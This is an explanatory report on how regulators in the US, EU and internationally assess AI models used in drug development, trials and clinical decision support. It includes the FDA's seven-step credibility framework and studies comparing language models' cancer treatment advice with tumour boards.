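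Free evidence of this kind is scarcest for the shelved drugs that Formation Bio hopes to find. Someone ran the trial, so the company could discover that Delphi had given too much weight to the consensus. If Delphi underrated a shelved drug for the same reason, the drug would probably stay on the shelf, and no trial would expose the mistake.

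## What must be shown before an AI-supported decision affects patients?

A fund that uses AI only to choose its purchases can decide for itself how thoroughly to test the model. But a company that offers a model's output as evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality must convince a regulator that the output is reliable. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, describes seven steps a company might take to do this. Other rules protect participants in drug trials, and separate rules cover software that advises doctors on individual patients.

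### Seven steps for one safety decision

The FDA explains its approach with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, all participants stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. Some turned out to be at low risk, so the company now wants to use a model to decide who can go home.

In step 1, the company states the question: which participants are at low risk and do not need to stay in hospital? In step 2, it defines the "context of use", meaning what the model will do and what other evidence the company will use. Here, the model predicts each person's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and that prediction alone determines who goes home.

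Step 3 is to rate the risk of relying on the model, based on the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. In the FDA's second example, a camera system checks the fill level of each vial of Drug B, an injectable drug.

| Example | Model's influence | Consequence of an error | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A: the model alone decides who goes home | High | High: a severe reaction away from proper treatment | High |
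| Drug B: staff also measure a sample of vials from every batch | Low | High: patients could receive the wrong dose | Medium |

The company has to rate the consequence of an error regardless of how it uses the model, so the model's accuracy cannot justify a lower rating. It can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, such as a separate blood test for Drug A. Review by a doctor who sees only the model's score would reduce that influence much less, because automation bias could lead the doctor to simply follow the score.

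Step 4 is a plan for testing the model, which is stricter and more detailed when the risk is higher. The company describes the model and its training data, explains why those data suit the new trial, and tests the model on independent data, such as data from a different trial. It reports every performance figure with a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the FDA wants the company to evaluate the two together rather than the model alone.

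The FDA does not take Drug A beyond step 3, but hypothetical numbers show how demanding the test could be. Suppose 5% of participants have the reaction. Overall accuracy means little for an event this rare, so the test should focus on the share of reactions the model misses. If the test data covered 400 people and the model flagged all 20 who had the reaction, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. In a new trial of 400 people, nearly three could then have a life-threatening reaction at home. To lower that limit to 1%, the model would have to flag about 300 reactions without missing any, and few companies would have that many cases.

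The company carries out the plan in step 5 and reports the results, including any departures from the plan, in step 6. In step 7, the company or the FDA may conclude that the model is not good enough for its purpose. The company can then add other evidence, test more rigorously or gather more data, add safeguards, change the modelling method, or stop using the model for that purpose. With Drug A, the company might shorten the hospital stay instead of eliminating it. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with its staff early, because a company that waits until step 7 may find that it ran the wrong test.

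A model that passes testing can also perform worse later if new patients differ from those in its training data or if someone updates it. The FDA recommends monitoring models while they remain in use and retesting them after significant changes.

### A draft that leaves out drug discovery

The guidance is not binding and apparently remains a draft. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026) still called it a draft on 18 October 2026, and there is no sign of a final version since. However, a lawyer in Troutman's *Navigating FDAs 2025 AI Guidance* (2025) explains that some FDA drafts stay drafts for years and that companies follow them anyway when they have nothing better to go on.

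Bilodeau (2026) reported in July, in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, that the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer had both left. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who was a named contact for the draft, told PharmaVoice that she expected no change in policy on how drug companies use AI. However, under an executive order, the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so anyone looking for its rules may need to search for both terms.

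The draft does not cover drug discovery. It also excludes internal uses, such as allocating resources, that do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. The FDA does not mention investment, but a decision to buy one drug rather than another is not evidence about either drug. Formation Bio's searches and forecasts therefore almost certainly fall outside the guidance, as does Every Cure's ranking of drug–disease pairs. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, the industry group PhRMA supported the exclusion of internal uses and also asked the FDA to state that it has no authority over such models.

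Whether the guidance applies to a model depends on how the model is used. A company can rank 10,000 molecules by predicted toxicity without having to justify the model to anyone. If it later cites the same model's prediction as a reason to run fewer animal studies, the guidance applies. A buyer who finds AI predictions in a seller's file should ask whether the seller plans to show them to a regulator. If so, the buyer will have to take over defending them.

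### European and international rules

In a 2024 reflection paper, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, treats AI in drug discovery as generally low-risk because a poor model mainly harms the company that relied on it. If the results become part of the evidence submitted to a regulator, the EMA expects the company to meet the standards for laboratory and animal research. It is stricter about late-stage trials, where it wants companies to lock a model in advance rather than let it keep learning from the trial's data.

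In March 2025, the EMA accepted an AI tool, AIM-NASH, for use in trials of a serious fatty liver disease. The tool helps a pathologist grade liver biopsies, which specialists often grade differently. The evidence indicated that one pathologist using the tool gave less variable results than the usual standard, a consensus of three pathologists. The EMA accepted the tool for use under a pathologist's supervision and for one stated purpose, a limit close to what the FDA calls a context of use.

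The two agencies published ten joint principles in January 2026. They call for a clear context of use, testing in proportion to risk, documented data and continued monitoring. They apply from early research through to the surveillance of drugs already on sale. The principles are broad, create no new legal duties and don't specify what miss rate the FDA would accept for Drug A.

ICH M15 is an international guideline on model-informed drug development, written jointly by regulators and the drug industry. It covers mathematical models more generally, such as one that uses data from adults to predict a suitable dose for children. Like an assessment under the FDA's framework, an M15 assessment starts with the question and the context of use, then covers the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. It also covers how far the proposed use departs from what regulators normally expect.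 A company that has prepared a dosing model under M15 will therefore have done much of the thinking that the FDA asks for with AI.

### Human checks on every trial

A company has to satisfy several groups of people before and during a trial, no matter how it found its drug. The FDA's draft does not change these protections. The table follows the American rules. Its right-hand column is an interpretation, because none of the rules specifically requires a company to disclose that AI chose the drug.

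| Check | What the reviewers consider | Would they learn of AI's role? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's review before the trial | Laboratory and animal results, manufacturing, the protocol and the reasons for the study | Drug: only if the company mentions it. Dose: yes, if a prediction helps to justify it. Participants: yes, if the protocol uses a model to select or monitor them |
| Ethics committee | Whether the risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, whether selection is fair, and the consent form | Drug: rarely. Dose: if the documents explain it. Participants: yes, if it is in the protocol |
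| Participant's consent | The purpose, procedures, foreseeable risks and alternatives | Drug and dose: probably not. Participants: they should, if a model affects their care |
| Investigator, the doctor responsible at a trial site | Whether each participant is safe and staff follow the protocol | Drug and dose: only if the company's documents say so. Participants: yes, because staff must use the model |
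| Independent safety committee | Side effects and results as they accumulate | Drug: rarely. Dose and participants: from the protocol, if it mentions the model |

A company normally has to wait 30 days after applying to the FDA before giving anyone the first dose, and the FDA can stop the trial during that time or later. An ethics committee must approve the trial separately. The investigator reports serious side effects to the company, which must report the unexpected ones to the FDA if the drug may have caused them. Independent safety committees are common in large trials, but American rules do not require them for most studies.

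Reviewers seldom hear how a company found its drug, but this matters little for safety. A compound that damages the liver in animals does so whether a chemist or a model proposed it, and reviewers see the animal results either way. They have more reason to ask how the company chose the starting dose, because the first participants take it before anyone knows how people will react. If that dose comes partly from a prediction, reviewers need to know what dose the company would have chosen without the prediction.

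Using AI to select a trial's participants can also affect what the trial proves. Suppose a model picks patients who are likely to respond, and the drug works in 60% of them. Doctors could not expect the same rate in patients the model would have rejected, and they might need the model to decide whom to treat. A regulator would then have to assess the model along with the drug.

In the United States, researchers can often study an approved drug in a new disease without applying to the FDA, if they do not intend the results to support a new use on the label or in advertising, and if the dose, the way the drug is given and the choice of patients do not significantly increase the risk. They still need approval from an ethics committee and consent from the participants. For some of the matches that Every Cure's software proposes, the ethics committee may therefore be the only outside body that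 reviews the plan before patients take the drug.

The FDA has also proposed a pilot programme to study how AI could improve early-phase trials. Companies and academics asked the agency to clarify the programme's aims and to set specific measures of success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

### Software that advises on one patient's treatment

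A cancer specialist who asks a language model which drug to give a patient is not running a trial, so most of these checks do not apply. In the United States, much depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software falls outside that category if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a treatment guideline.
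- It supports a health professional's decision, so advice given directly to patients does not qualify.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A tool that analyzes a patient's notes and suggests a drug to an oncologist, with links to the relevant guideline, might meet all four criteria, but it would not if it also analyzed the patient's scans. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to tools that offer a single recommendation, as long as only one recommendation is clinically appropriate.

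The fourth condition is the hardest to apply to a language model. A doctor can check a guideline that the model cites, but the model's written explanation may not reflect how it produced the answer. The legal test is whether the doctor *can* review the reasoning, which is much easier to establish than whether a busy doctor will do so.

The FDA is reconsidering how to regulate such tools. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" and potential of generative AI in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The agency is considering a competency-based approach (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic hospitals build and use themselves, rather than leave it unregulated or apply the rules for commercial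 devices (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

The EU puts more duties on the hospital. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect most clinical decision-support tools to count as high-risk under the Act. A hospital that uses a high-risk tool must follow its instructions, monitor it, keep logs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must also design the tool so that those people can stay alert to automation bias. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready.

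Dennstädt and colleagues write that the high-risk duties take effect in August 2026. The original Act set that date for some systems, such as those that triage emergency patients, and August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so a hospital should check the amended law rather than rely on the original dates.

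The Act exempts AI that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A model that only ranks molecules in a drug company's laboratory would probably qualify. It also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A hospital could not avoid its duties by calling a tool experimental while doctors used it to choose patients' treatment.

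### The same patient, asked about four times

A cancer patient's treatment often depends on a tumour board, a meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, tested whether language models would reach the same decisions as the board at a South Korean hospital. They summarised 107 cases, mostly cancers of the bile ducts and pancreas, and asked four models to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests. They gave each model every case four times, in separate sessions.

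The models often changed their advice when asked again, even though nothing about the patient had changed. Gemini 3 Pro was the most consistent, but 12.8% of its later answers differed from its first. For GPT-4o, an older model, the figure was 30.2%. As with DeepSeek's trial forecasts, someone who asked only once would not notice the inconsistency.

The first answers agreed with the board in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases, depending on the model. The board chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so recommending it to everyone would have matched the board in 72.0% of cases, only one case fewer than the best model. Using each model's most frequent answer raised agreement to between 66.3% and 74.5%, but this calculation excludes five to ten cases per model in which no single answer was the most frequent.

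The models were worse at recommending surgery than chemotherapy, with F1 scores of 0.40 to 0.52 for surgery and 0.62 to 0.84 for chemotherapy. They had only text, while the specialists who decide whether a tumour can be removed study the scans. All four models disagreed with the board in 17 cases. This was more common when the board had little confidence in its decision, although there were only seven low-confidence cases.

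Agreement with a board does not prove that a treatment is good, because the board may be wrong. Neither Jo and colleagues nor *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* compared patient outcomes. In the melanoma study, ChatGPT-5 Thinking agreed best with specialists, and two other models did considerably worse. Consistency does not prove that a treatment is good either, since a rule that recommended chemotherapy to everyone would be perfectly consistent.

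*Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies with 3,845 patients and found that models did best on common cancers with clear guidelines. Agreement was lower for rare cancers such as sarcoma, and even across the breast cancer studies it ranged from 16% to 94%. In uncertain brain tumour cases, one model tended to recommend treatment where specialists might have preferred to wait. Only nine studies repeated their questions, and only four distinguished serious disagreements from minor ones. Most of the models are now old, so the review is better evidence of weak testing than of what current models can do.

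The severity of an AI tool's errors matters a great deal. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* reports that ChatGPT's advice fully matched German guidelines in 21 of 30 cases. The deviation was minor in four of the others and major in five. The 70% agreement rate alone would not distinguish a slightly different drug schedule from the wrong treatment.

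Giving a model relevant documents may help more than training it on medical text. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, a general model with access to guidelines agreed with the board more often than a specialised medical model without them. The comparison was uneven, though, and the medical model might also have improved with the guidelines.

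A model can help a tumor board even if it is unfit to replace one. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested two small models during the care of 17 patients. In 16 cases, the first model agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure. The second agreed in ten. In one case, the first model flagged a finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up, and the board changed its recommendation. That suggestion was easy to check, unlike a treatment decision.

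In *Generative AI and large language models in medicine*, an editorial on 34 papers, Sufi and Mahmoud (2026) likewise consider drafting and summarising suitable for supervised use now, but want treatment recommendations tested prospectively, on new patients as they arrive. They also point out that developers update models, so a hospital may be using a different product from the one it tested. Before relying on a model, a hospital could run a set of its own past cases through it several times, count the serious errors and repeat the test after each update.

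Rose, Clemens and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization*, propose adding fixed rules to check doses, drug interactions and reasons not to prescribe a drug. Unlike a language model, these rules would behave the same way every time. Clinicians would keep full authority over the decision, and the system would record each time they rejected its advice. The design has not yet been tested on patients.

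### Safe enough to test, but was it the best choice?

One can argue that regulators need no special rules for AI-selected drugs, because a trial tests the drug and not the method that found it. *Exploiting artificial intelligence in precision oncology* (Goda and Abdel-Aziz, 2025) describes a model called DrugCell, which predicted that lenalidomide would work well against acute myeloid leukaemia in combination with a class of drugs that includes azacitidine. A pooled analysis also suggested that adding lenalidomide to azacitidine might work better than azacitidine alone, but randomised trials found no added benefit. The trials would have had the same result if a person had proposed the combination.

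The objection is that none of these checks reveals whether the company passed over a better candidate. Suppose a rare disease has only 60 patients who could join a trial. Drug A has a 20% chance of helping them and drug B has a 35% chance, but a model wrongly ranks A first. Both look safe in animals, so the regulator and the ethics committee would allow either, and they have no reason to ask about B when the company proposes to test A. The trial of A probably fails, and years may pass before enough patients are available to test B.

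Approval does not solve this problem either. The FDA generally requires evidence that a drug works, not that it works better than every alternative. The EU's joint assessments compare new cancer drugs with other treatments, but they cannot include a drug that nobody developed.

Companies should not have to prove that they chose the best candidate. They have never had to do so for drugs that people selected, and they could not do it reliably now, because published models predict Phase II results barely better than a constant 50% forecast. A regulator that demanded a comparison would mostly receive unreliable predictions. Funders are in a better position to ask which candidates came second and third, and why they were not chosen. For a rare disease, where one trial may enroll most of the available patients, an ethics committee could reasonably ask the same question.

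The objection is much stronger when AI advises on an individual patient, because the alternatives already exist and missing the best one can harm the patient. A recommendation for chemotherapy can satisfy every safety rule, with an approved drug at the correct dose, and still harm someone whom surgery could have cured. A hospital that tests such a tool should therefore count the better treatments the tool fails to suggest as well as the dangerous ones it recommends.
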